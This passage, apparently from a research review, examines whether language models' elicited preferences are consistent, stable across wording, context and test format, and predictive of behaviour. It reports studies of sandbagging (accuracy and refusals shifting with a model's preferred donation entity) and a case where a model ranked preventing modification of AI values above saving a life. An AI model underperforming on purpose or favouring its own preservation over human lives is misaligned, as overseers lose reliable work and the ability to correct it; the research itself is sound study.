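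Fixing the order does not remove position bias, however. Suppose a model has one ordering, with scores of 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, and whichever option comes first gains 1 point. If C always precedes A and B, and A always precedes B, the model picks A over B 82% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 73%. It therefore shows a deficit of 9 points even though it has a single ordering. Averaging over both orders gives 60%, 77% and 84%, with no deficit. So the pooled test allows for position bias and the repeated test allows for wording, but neither allows for both. The labels could also cause errors, because each pair keeps the same two letters throughout the published algorithm. If a model favoured certain letters, that would distort the pair's results in every condition.

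### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

If the inconsistency is real, one explanation is that a model has several preference orderings, each consistent in itself, and switches between them. For example, it might pick one of three orderings at random before each answer.

| Ordering in use | Share of answers | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | B | B | C |
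| C, A, B | 1/3 | A | C | C |
| All answers together | | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

The combined answers form the same cycle as those of the three labellers in the last section, although each answer follows a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues think this could happen in language models because the models are trained on text from millions of authors with conflicting values and on preference labels from many annotators.

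To look for such orderings, they use a mixture Bradley-Terry model. It gives each ordering k a share πₖ of the answers, its own set of scores sₖ, and a probability αₖ of ignoring the scores and tossing a coin:

P(A over B) = sum over k of πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ( sₖ(A) − sₖ(B) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function. The coin toss allows for models that decline to choose, especially in moral dilemmas, and say they are picking at random. The fit allows up to five orderings and favours fewer.

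The team summarises the result as an effective number of orderings, which takes their shares into account. Two orderings with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning the estimation procedure didn't reliably settle on one answer.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Isotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
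| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

One ordering is enough in eight of the 28 cases. The larger counts are less certain. Two are close to the maximum of five, so those cases may require more orderings than the fit allowed. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered the scores less accurately with five known orderings than with fewer.

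The eight cases with one ordering also pose a problem for the explanation. In all of them, the test within fixed wording and order had rejected a single noisy ordering, and for OLMo 3 on isotopes the excess deficit was 7.7 points. Yet fitting the mixture model revealed no second ordering. Something else must be causing the inconsistency in these cases, and it could also cause some of the inconsistency in the other 20.

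### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A formula with five sets of scores always fits its training data at least as well as a formula with one. Chawla and colleagues therefore set aside all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted each formula to the rest, and predicted how often each item would win in the held-out pairs. They did this five times, holding out each pair once.

The mixture predicted these rates as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and isotopes. For cities and jokes it was small or absent, which the paper attributes to the fits finding close to one ordering there. That explanation doesn't match the table above, where five of the seven models have well over one ordering for jokes and four have at least two for cities. The extra orderings therefore improved prediction little on those tasks, which is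 a reason to doubt that they describe anything stable in the models.

### Several preferences or a better fit?

The human results are the clearest case for reading the orderings as values, because the formula seems to have separated two recognisable moral outlooks. Fitting the same formula to human answers to the moral dilemmas produced three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the answers, favours sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favours sparing doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B's only ordering resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

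The orderings in Gemma 3 12B are harder to interpret. Under one of them, the model spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. On the factual tasks, multiple orderings can hardly reflect multiple values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it 41st in its main ordering and third in two others, which together account for 41% of the answers. The model seems uncertain about Denver, and the formula can represent that uncertainty only by adding whole orderings.

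Chawla and colleagues accept this, and attribute the extra orderings to plural values in moral tasks and to persistent confusion in factual ones. But they base this distinction on the subject of the question, because the formula gives the same kind of output for both. A model could also be confused about a moral dilemma, for instance if it reads the same description differently at different times.

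Pairwise answers often can't show whether a model has several orderings. A model that uses the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each option in a pair 50% of the time, and so does a model that chooses at random. Because each question is answered separately, an answer can't be traced to the ordering that produced it. The team suggests looking for independent evidence in reasoning traces and internal activations. If the orderings are real, something in the model should indicate which one is active before it answers.

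### A test that allows any number of orderings

The mixture Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular formula for the noise. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided this assumption by asking whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce a language model's choice probabilities. For any three options, the frequencies of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must add up to at most 2, the limit from the last section. With more than five options, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

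The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical wellbeing, which gives 21 pairs of principles. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so their data contain no sampling noise.

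A single ranking predicted the more probable answer to every pair in 36 of the 60 sets. The language model chose the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets. A mixture of rankings could reproduce the probabilities in 13 sets. The Bradley-Terry model, the Thurstonian model and their mixtures are all mixtures of rankings, because each random draw of the options' values puts the options in some order. None of these models can therefore fit the other 47 sets exactly.

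An exact fit is a demanding standard, because even a very decisive model can miss it by a small margin. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only 99% of the time, exceeds the limit. Each set also used only one order of presentation, so position bias could have affected the choices. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, either the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases.

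Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini passed the mixture test with the averaged probabilities, although it had failed on every separate set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from the separate sets. They call this an aggregation artefact. Part of the change may be legitimate, since averaging over both orders reduces position bias. But the average also combines wrongs of different severity, and a ranking that appears only after combining different questions may not describe the model's answer to any of them.

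### Whether stated prices add up

Ford and colleagues tested a stricter kind of consistency, in the size of a preference as well as its direction. They asked six models to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms in dollars for a person described in the prompt, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare or someone who mainly wants a short trip. They asked for either a maximum price or the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. Each model answered all 300 questions 15 times.

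If one utility function explains a person's answers, every item has a fixed dollar value to that person, and an offer is worth that value minus its price. The global test finds the values that best fit all the average answers for one person and one type of item. The remaining error is the root mean square difference between those answers and the ones the values imply. To allow for chance, the researchers simulated answers that matched the fitted values on average but varied as much as the real ones, and refitted the values 2,000 times.

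With three people for each type of item, each model took nine such tests. After a correction for multiple testing, five models failed all nine and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The table shows the remaining error, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
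| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error on hotels. Its answers to the same question vary more, so chance can explain a larger discrepancy. For one apartment hunter, Qwen's error of $67 was compatible with chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 failed with an error of $28. Counting failed tests would make the noisier model look more consistent.

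The hotel results call for some caution. The test combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so some offers were absurd. It also assumes that every dollar counts the same, but a person on a budget may not treat a rise from $550 to $1,000 like one from $100 to $550. Finally, the hotel fit had only three adjustable values for 23 questions, while the flight fit had 19 for 38, so the hotel fit could accommodate less inconsistency.

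Two further tests show where the disagreement lies. The path test compares a direct answer with a sum of smaller steps. If a model values offer B at $30 more than offer A, and offer C at $40 more than B, it should value C at $70 more than A. Depending on the model, between 6% and 69% of 96 such comparisons showed a discrepancy too large to be explained by chance. The other test compares stated prices with stated differences, as in the hotel-room example in the last section. Between 42% and 88% of its 48 comparisons showed such a discrepancy, again depending on the model.

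Most of these discrepancies change only the size of the preference. But when stated prices were compared with stated differences, the two methods gave clearly opposite preferences in one to six of the 48 cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a booking assistant that relied on one method would choose a different flight or room from one that relied on the other.

Smaller steps made the path test harder to pass. On four paths that varied one feature, such as floor area, Claude Opus 4.8's average error rose from 5.7% of the price with two steps to 17.1% with sixteen, and GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 8.3% to 36.2%. Rounding may contribute to this. If a model never gives a difference below $5, its answers for sixteen tiny improvements add up to at least $80.

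These answers are estimates of what someone else would pay, so the study is better evidence about the measuring method than about the models' own preferences. Even perfectly consistent prices would not reveal those preferences. The failures still matter for extraction, because measuring a model's own preferences in dollars, points or another common unit requires the answers to different questions to agree in the same way. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices are known to depend on how a question is framed.

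### Why larger models can still look coherent

These failures seem to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent and the largest have almost no cycles. Newer work broadly supports that finding. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and found fewer cycles in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out six models with strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the same exclusion left a weak correlation of −0.25 that could be due to chance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

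Much of the conflict comes from differences between the measures. Cycles and predictive accuracy depend mainly on which option wins more often, while the deficit depends on how often it wins. In the kayak example, the less consistent chooser looks perfectly coherent when judged by cycles and predictive accuracy, but it has a deficit of 25 points.

The options also differ. Fifty jokes or fifty pedestrians are much closer to one another in value than the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, and one would expect inconsistency to show mainly in close comparisons.

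The models Chawla and colleagues tested are also small by current standards, and the differences among them partly fit the trend. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest, had the largest excess deficit on jokes, moral dilemmas and cities. Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess deficit than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. But on the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B had an excess deficit of 8.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the older and smaller Qwen 2.5 14B.

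Scale alone can't reconcile the results, because Ford and colleagues also tested much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had smaller errors on apartments and hotels than the three open-weight models, yet they failed every global test. Their answers were mostly consistent about which offer was better, but often inconsistent about how much better it was. A fitted utility function may therefore rank a strong model's options well and still misstate the differences in utility between them. This matters most for results calculated from those differences, such as GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries.

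## Do the preferences survive a change of wording, context or test format?

The consistency tests in the last section mostly compared a model's answers to one kind of question. A model could pass them and still answer differently when someone rewords the question, places it inside another task or asks for a price instead of a choice. People who report that a model prefers one outcome to another usually mean that the preference would survive such changes.

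### Reordered options and reworded questions

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) first tested the effect of changes that should make no difference. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had four answers on a scale, for instance from "very important" to "not at all important". In some versions they reversed the scale, and in some they asked for the number of an answer instead of its text.

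The surveys also record how people in 15 countries answered. On a range from 0 to 1, the countries' answers have a standard deviation of 0.114. Reversing the scale or changing the type of answer often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The country whose values a model's seem to resemble could therefore depend on the version of the questionnaire.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 600 pairs of letters. Rating the two letters together rather than separately had an effect of at most 0.17 on the normalised ratings for any of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for a justification before the rating had an effect of up to 0.77. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed the ratings significantly on three dimensions.

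Khan and colleagues treat the change of role as trivial, but a hiring manager and an applicant want different things from a letter, so some difference in the model's answers would be reasonable. Asking for a justification also makes the model work through the question before it answers. The reversed scales are better evidence of instability than either of these changes.

The form of the answer can also change how strongly a model seems to favour a task. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs from a list of twelve tasks, including designing a water filter, engineering a lethal virus and doing nothing. They replied either in free text or in a fixed structure that forced a choice. In a Bradley-Terry fit with doing nothing set to zero, each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but some ratings differed substantially in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals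 didn't overlap. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which left fewer comparisons for rating those tasks.

Some rankings hardly depend on wording. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had models choose between two films at a time from a list of 200. They asked four of the larger models which film they preferred, which they liked more, or which was closer to their taste. For each model, the average correlation between the three resulting rankings was between 0.84 and 0.88. Repeating the first question in separate runs gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across all eight models in the study, so changing the wording added little to the variation between runs.

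### When "no preference" is an option

Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers mostly result from how the question is asked, and that it is a mistake to read them as deep biases in the model.

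This goes a little too far. If GPT-4o had no leaning at all, its forced answers would favour each country about equally often, but they formed a hierarchy. The leaning no longer shows on the five-point scale, where the model can say that lives count equally. This could be because the leaning is weak, or because GPT-4o has learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to such questions. The difference matters in use because a system that has to pick one of two applicants can't give a neutral answer.

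### The same choice in an article, an essay or a Reddit post

Models seldom face these choices as standalone questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied the deployment context, the larger task a model is working on when it has to choose. In the neutral context, the model saw only the question. In the other four, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. These prompts included a line before the question naming the writing task and a line after the options instructing the model to reason within it. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B". The broad patterns were the same when the test was repeated with single-token answers.

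Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices, about half of them between countries. For example, the models chose which of two countries had better vibes, had more beautiful people, was more democratic or had a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in each pair of contexts, and they found a significant difference in 37% of 300 tests.

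To see whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect, they gave Llama 3.3 70B paraphrased questions and varied its sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10% of tests and temperature in 5%, the rate expected by chance. Deployment context made a significant difference in 37% of tests on this model.

The other choices were between 50 outcomes, including averted deaths in seven world regions, sums of money, and the shutdown of the AI itself. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model in each context, always setting the utility of "no change" to zero. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But this list is also very varied, from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so the high correlation is little evidence that outcomes of similar value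 keep their order.

The rank of single outcomes changed significantly in 22% of the comparisons between two contexts, and the average change was 2.5 places out of 50. Outcomes about animals moved by 3.1 places on average, those about human lives by 2.9 and world events by 1.4. Some of these shifts would matter to a safety auditor. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification of an AI's values above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

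Reddit posts produced the largest changes, and the neutral context, a bare question, was the second most unusual. Earlier studies assumed that the neutral context showed a model's preferences without outside influence. These results suggest that it is just another context and not an especially typical one.

### How far the exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues calculate an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities. Suppose that, in the neutral context, averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, so the exchange rate is 2. If the utilities are 3.2 and 0.8 in the context of a Reddit post, the exchange rate doubles to 4, even though averting a death still ranks first.

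For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate changed by an average factor of 1.55 between any two contexts. When the researchers priced human lives against large sums of money, the highest rate was typically 1.89 times the lowest.

The figure of 2.47 somewhat overstates the effect of context, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why the rate changed by a factor of 38 or more for one pair in twenty. These ratios differ from the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, which compare numbers of lives, but both depend on the size of the gaps between utilities.

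Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the context may change the model's choice by altering its estimate of what the user expects, rather than by changing its preferences. This is especially likely with a vlog script, because the model writes in the first person on the user's behalf.

### Fifteen outcomes in five test formats

Studies of models' preferences have reached conflicting conclusions, but they used different models, outcomes and test formats, so nobody could tell which difference was responsible. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the format. The 15 outcomes all concern the possible welfare of AI systems and include shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and losing memory between conversations. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

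In one format the model had to choose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted which of two outcomes it would choose. Two more were versions of the game in which a model gives up points to avoid a penalty, with the size of the penalty given in numbers in one version and in words in the other. In the last format, the model stated directly how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another. Hung tested every outcome on every model in every format, repeated the procedure five times, and collected 11,400 scored answers.

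The analysis uses generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues presented in 1972. Researchers use the theory to estimate how far a test result depends on the conditions of testing. Suppose several examiners mark essays by the same students. Marks vary because some students write better, because some examiners are strict, and because a particular examiner likes a particular student's style. The theory provides a way to estimate the size of each source of variation. If the examiners rank the students very differently, a single examiner's mark is a poor guide to the student's ability.

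Here the models correspond to the students and the test formats to the examiners. The table shows the estimates for the five models with complete data.

| Source of variation in the scores | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that score high or low with all models and formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Outcomes that score differently in different formats, for all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
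| A model's own leaning on an outcome, the same in every format | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| A model's own leaning on an outcome, different in different formats | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The preferences that set models apart from one another have a total variance of 0.2242. Of this, 0.1963, or 87.6%, lies in the combination of model, format and outcome, and so changes with the format. Noise alone would create some apparent dependence on format, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which every format measured the same preferences. In these simulations, the share that varied with format averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%.

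The same variances give a reliability, which is the share of the variation in models' averaged scores that reflects leanings stable across formats. Averaging over five formats divides the format-dependent variance by 5, and averaging over five repeats in each format divides the variance between repeats by 25:

reliability = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With one format and one repeat, reliability is 0.05. Ten repeats instead of five would raise it only from 0.348 to 0.378, because repeating a question doesn't remove the effect of its format. A study with five repeats would need about 38 formats to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

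### What the 87.6% leaves out

This percentage describes the differences between models, so it depends on how much they differ. If five models had identical, perfectly stable preferences, any measured differences between them would come from format and noise. The five models in the analysis are similar, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between their average scores. The differences between them can therefore have low reliability even if the models share some stable preferences.

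The correlations between formats are stronger evidence of a problem, because they don't depend on differences between models. Averaged over all eight models, scores from forced choices correlated at 0.99 with scores from predictions of those choices, and scores from the two versions of the points game correlated at 0.86. But forced-choice scores correlated at 0.01 with scores from the numerical points game and at −0.29 with those from the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal version, and a mistake about which end of its scale was favourable could have made that correlation negative, but the 0.01 correlation doesn't depend on that wording.

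Some disagreement is expected because only the points game gives the model a goal. An auditor could accept both sets of answers as accurate and still have no single ranking to report.

Reliability also varied between outcomes. It was 0.89 for human oversight and 0.77 for receiving criticism, so the formats gave fairly consistent results there about how the models differ. It was zero for the deletion of a model's weights, a cut in computing capacity, memory across conversations and the option to leave a distressing conversation. A zero means the study could not detect stable differences between the models; it does not show that the models are indifferent. With only five models, the estimates for single outcomes are rough.

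Hung dropped Claude, Llama and Hermes, a model built on Llama, because the method needs a score in every cell. Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of questions and often ran past the length limit. Claude gave usable answers to 63% and refused 18%, and when asked for exchange rates, it gave zero as its answer on every item that could be scored. Missing answers are also a kind of dependence on format, but the 87.6% figure doesn't count them.

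Because the formats use different units, Hung also standardised the scores for each combination of model and format. This removes any overall difference between models, so the study can't show whether one model is more averse to everything on the list than another. It can also magnify noise. Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange-rate answers were zero, and standardising gives the few exceptions as much spread as any other set of scores. However, leaving out any one format gave figures between 81% and 93%, so the main result doesn't depend on the exchange-rate format.

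None of the five formats tested behaviour. Hung planned a task in which choices would carry a cost or reward, but didn't build it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a behavioural task. The two measures agreed more closely in some models and conditions than in others, and small changes to the prompts altered the responses. The researchers are uncertain whether they measured welfare.

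### Who is the chooser?

Answers are inconsistent only if the same chooser gave them, and it isn't obvious what the chooser is in a language model. *Studying AI Welfare Empirically* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three candidates, according to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Hung, Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026). The model is the trained network, which serves many conversations at once. An instance is a single run of the model, such as one conversation. A persona is a character the model plays, such as the helpful assistant, and many instances can share it.

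When Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play an evil character, its utilities bore little relation to those of the default assistant. Gemma's preferences are inconsistent across prompts if we treat the model as the chooser, but each persona may be perfectly consistent if we treat the two as separate choosers. Switching between personas might also explain some of the multiple orderings that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

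If the chooser is the instance, meaning the model within a single conversation, then the fitted utilities describe a population of choosers. The usual procedure starts a new conversation for every question, so twenty answers about one pair of options come from twenty instances. Testing a single instance would require asking it many questions in one conversation, where it could appear consistent by repeating its earlier answers.

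The evidence from the model's activations doesn't identify a single candidate. Gilg and colleagues took the direction in Gemma's activations that predicts the assistant's utilities and applied it to six other personas. It predicted each persona's utilities better than the assistant's utilities did. For the evil character, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the character's utilities. The intervention that had controlled the assistant's choices also shifted the choices of every persona they tested it on. The personas therefore share some of the mechanism that evaluates tasks. But the researchers found no clear sign of the common underlying preferences one might expect if a single agent were playing every persona.

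*Many Are My Names* (2026) reaches a similar result by breaking activations down into separate features. A core of features associated with the assistant remains active when a model plays a role in conversation, but is absent when the model writes a character in a story. The paper cautions that a shared core doesn't establish a shared subject of experience, nor do features specific to a persona establish a new one.

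Yoshizawa and Kanai report that Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose, on practical grounds, treating the assistant persona rather than the underlying network as the object of moral consideration. Yoshizawa and Kanai themselves argue that a persona isn't specific enough, because two agents can share one but build up different memories and commitments. An agent can also keep its memories when its developer replaces the underlying model. On their view, a preference belongs to the system that holds those memories and commitments as its own. Most of the preference tests described so far involve no lasting memory, so they provide little evidence about the preferences of such a system.

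### Telling a sensible change from an artefact

People's preferences depend on context too. Someone may love slow three-hour dramas and still suggest a comedy for a family evening, which is consistent because the two choices serve different people. Jee and Shaw found a similar pattern in language models. The larger models picked critically acclaimed but little-seen films over box-office hits in 78% to 88% of direct comparisons. When the researchers asked four of them what they would recommend to a general audience, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at only about 0.26 to 0.31.

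But this defence could explain away any inconsistency, because if every change to a prompt counts as a new context, each prompt can have its own utility function. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which changes ought to matter. Jee and Shaw did this. They required an average correlation above 0.80 between the three wordings that meant the same, and they expected the question about recommendations to produce a different ranking, which it did. Reversing the answer scale, as Khan and colleagues did in their surveys, gives a model no comparable reason to change its answer.

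All five models in the study by Trhlik and colleagues leaned more towards countries of the Global North in the neutral context and more towards the Global South in vlog scripts, relative to their own averages. The researchers take such patterns as a sign that contexts may activate distinct systems of judgement. But a systematic shift isn't necessarily a sensible one, because artefacts can be systematic too, such as GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" in close comparisons.

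Questions of fact are a useful check because a country's life expectancy is the same in a vlog as in a newspaper. Choices about life expectancy and democracy still changed significantly between contexts in 31% of tests, compared with 40% for matters of taste. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual choices changed more often than matters of taste, in 14 of 20 tests compared with 19 of 40. The shifts on factual questions were probably small, since the gap in average rank between North and South moved by only 0.4 places, compared with 1.9 on the other questions. Even so, some of the effect of context can't be a change in what the model values.

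A model's activations can help show whether its evaluation of an option has changed. When Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese", the scores from their preference direction predicted the resulting changes in choice with a correlation of 0.95. But these scores can also reflect the prompt's wording. When a prompt told the model to lie, the text-only scorer reversed its scores for true and false statements, although it had kept its original order under the evil prompt. The comparison therefore can't rule out an effect of wording in the lying case.

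A stricter test would vary context and format together. If writing for Reddit weakens a model's preference for money, its forced choices, its play in the points game and its stated exchange rates should all reflect that. A shift that appears in only one format is more likely to be an artefact of that format. Trhlik and colleagues varied the context of pairwise choices, and Hung varied the format within a single context, so neither study allows this comparison. Hung proposes adding deployment context as a next step.

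## Do extracted preferences predict what a model does?

A model's answers about its preferences can be consistent without predicting its behaviour elsewhere. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option is consistent, but there is no reason to expect it to work harder for that option. A noisy measure can still predict behaviour. If each answer matched the model's later behaviour only 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent answers would match it about 85% of the time. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else can be as high as the square root of its reliability, so even the reliability of 0.348 that Hung found across test formats allows a correlation of up to 0.59 with behaviour.

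The prediction also has to be about something new. An implicit reward only restates the policy's probabilities, so it is tested only when someone uses a summary of it to predict behaviour on new prompts. Fitted utilities can fail on held-out pairs, but the 92% accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o was on questions of the same kind as those used to fit the utilities.

### Advice and refusals

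In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five frontier models from two providers. They identify the models only as A to E. They were interested in sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model can sandbag in pursuit of its own goals only if its preferences affect its behaviour.

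The team chose 72 entities that people might donate to. Each model chose its preferred entity from every pair five times, and the team converted these choices into ratings like those used in chess. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models. When asked to sort the entities alphabetically, the models did so almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the rankings weren't arbitrary lists.

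The tests of behaviour used separate conversations, so earlier answers couldn't influence the model. In one test, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. The resulting ratings correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the amounts the model suggested correlated with the preference rankings at 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations are high partly because the questions are similar. Asking "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" may both prompt a judgement about which organisation does better work. Pairwise advice agreed with pairwise preferences more closely than the two preference measures agreed with each other, although they covered different numbers of entities. The result still matters because users may receive advice that follows a ranking they don't know about. In a revised abstract from August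 2026, Slama and colleagues describe the users as simulated people whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, and again report that its advice was in line with those preferences.

Models often declined to advise on such a subjective matter, so the team had made them begin their replies by agreeing to answer. When the team removed that opening, it repeated each question up to 100 times until it got a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When Models C, D and E refused to advise, they called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of cases for their favourite entities, but in only 51% to 61% for their least preferred.

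This doesn't show that the models refused because of their preferences. A controversial organisation might rank low and also trigger a trained reluctance to take sides, which would produce the same correlation. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and suggest changing the preferences directly to see whether the behaviour changes too.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares models' answers with their behaviour on a task that resembles the question less closely. The researchers gave thirteen models conflicting information from different kinds of source, such as a news organisation and a named individual, and observed which source each model favoured. They then asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct answers showed a preference in the same direction as the behaviour, but significantly stronger. In 38, they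 showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. The models also differed less in their direct answers than in their behaviour.

### Working harder for a preferred cause

A stronger test is whether a model does better work when an entity it prefers would benefit. Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the model it was helping a user in a competition, and that correct answers would let the user donate winnings to a named entity. The table gives correlations with preference across the 72 entities. In the last column, a positive number means more refusals for less preferred entities.

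| Model | Accuracy on 9,427 questions | Refusals on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | No significant correlation | Never refused |
| B | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | No significant correlation | 0.23 (not significant) |

Model D's correlation with accuracy missed the threshold the team had set in advance, but a negative correlation was significant on a second, smaller set of questions. Model D also refused more often when a preferred entity would benefit, though it refused less often in such cases when giving advice, so the same ranking predicts its refusals in opposite directions in the two tasks.

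The differences in accuracy were under one percentage point. For Model C, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. An effect this small can still produce a correlation of 0.64, because the correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, and thousands of questions per entity make even tiny differences detectable. Before the experiment, the team decided to count an effect in two models as weak evidence that preferences influence performance.

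They found no effect on longer tasks. Each model worked as an agent, with a command line, Python and web search, on 53 problems from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. The team compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and ran every combination of task and entity five times, for 1,325 runs per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If half the runs succeed and all are independent, chance can produce differences of nearly 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would have been too small to detect.

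Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Training to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences, in which case that influence could return in models with less of that training. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a ranking but have little influence on anything else. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart. The team also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it didn't test whether a model would plan to underperform.

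*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a test of effort in open-ended writing. The seven models whose utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison paired a text written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

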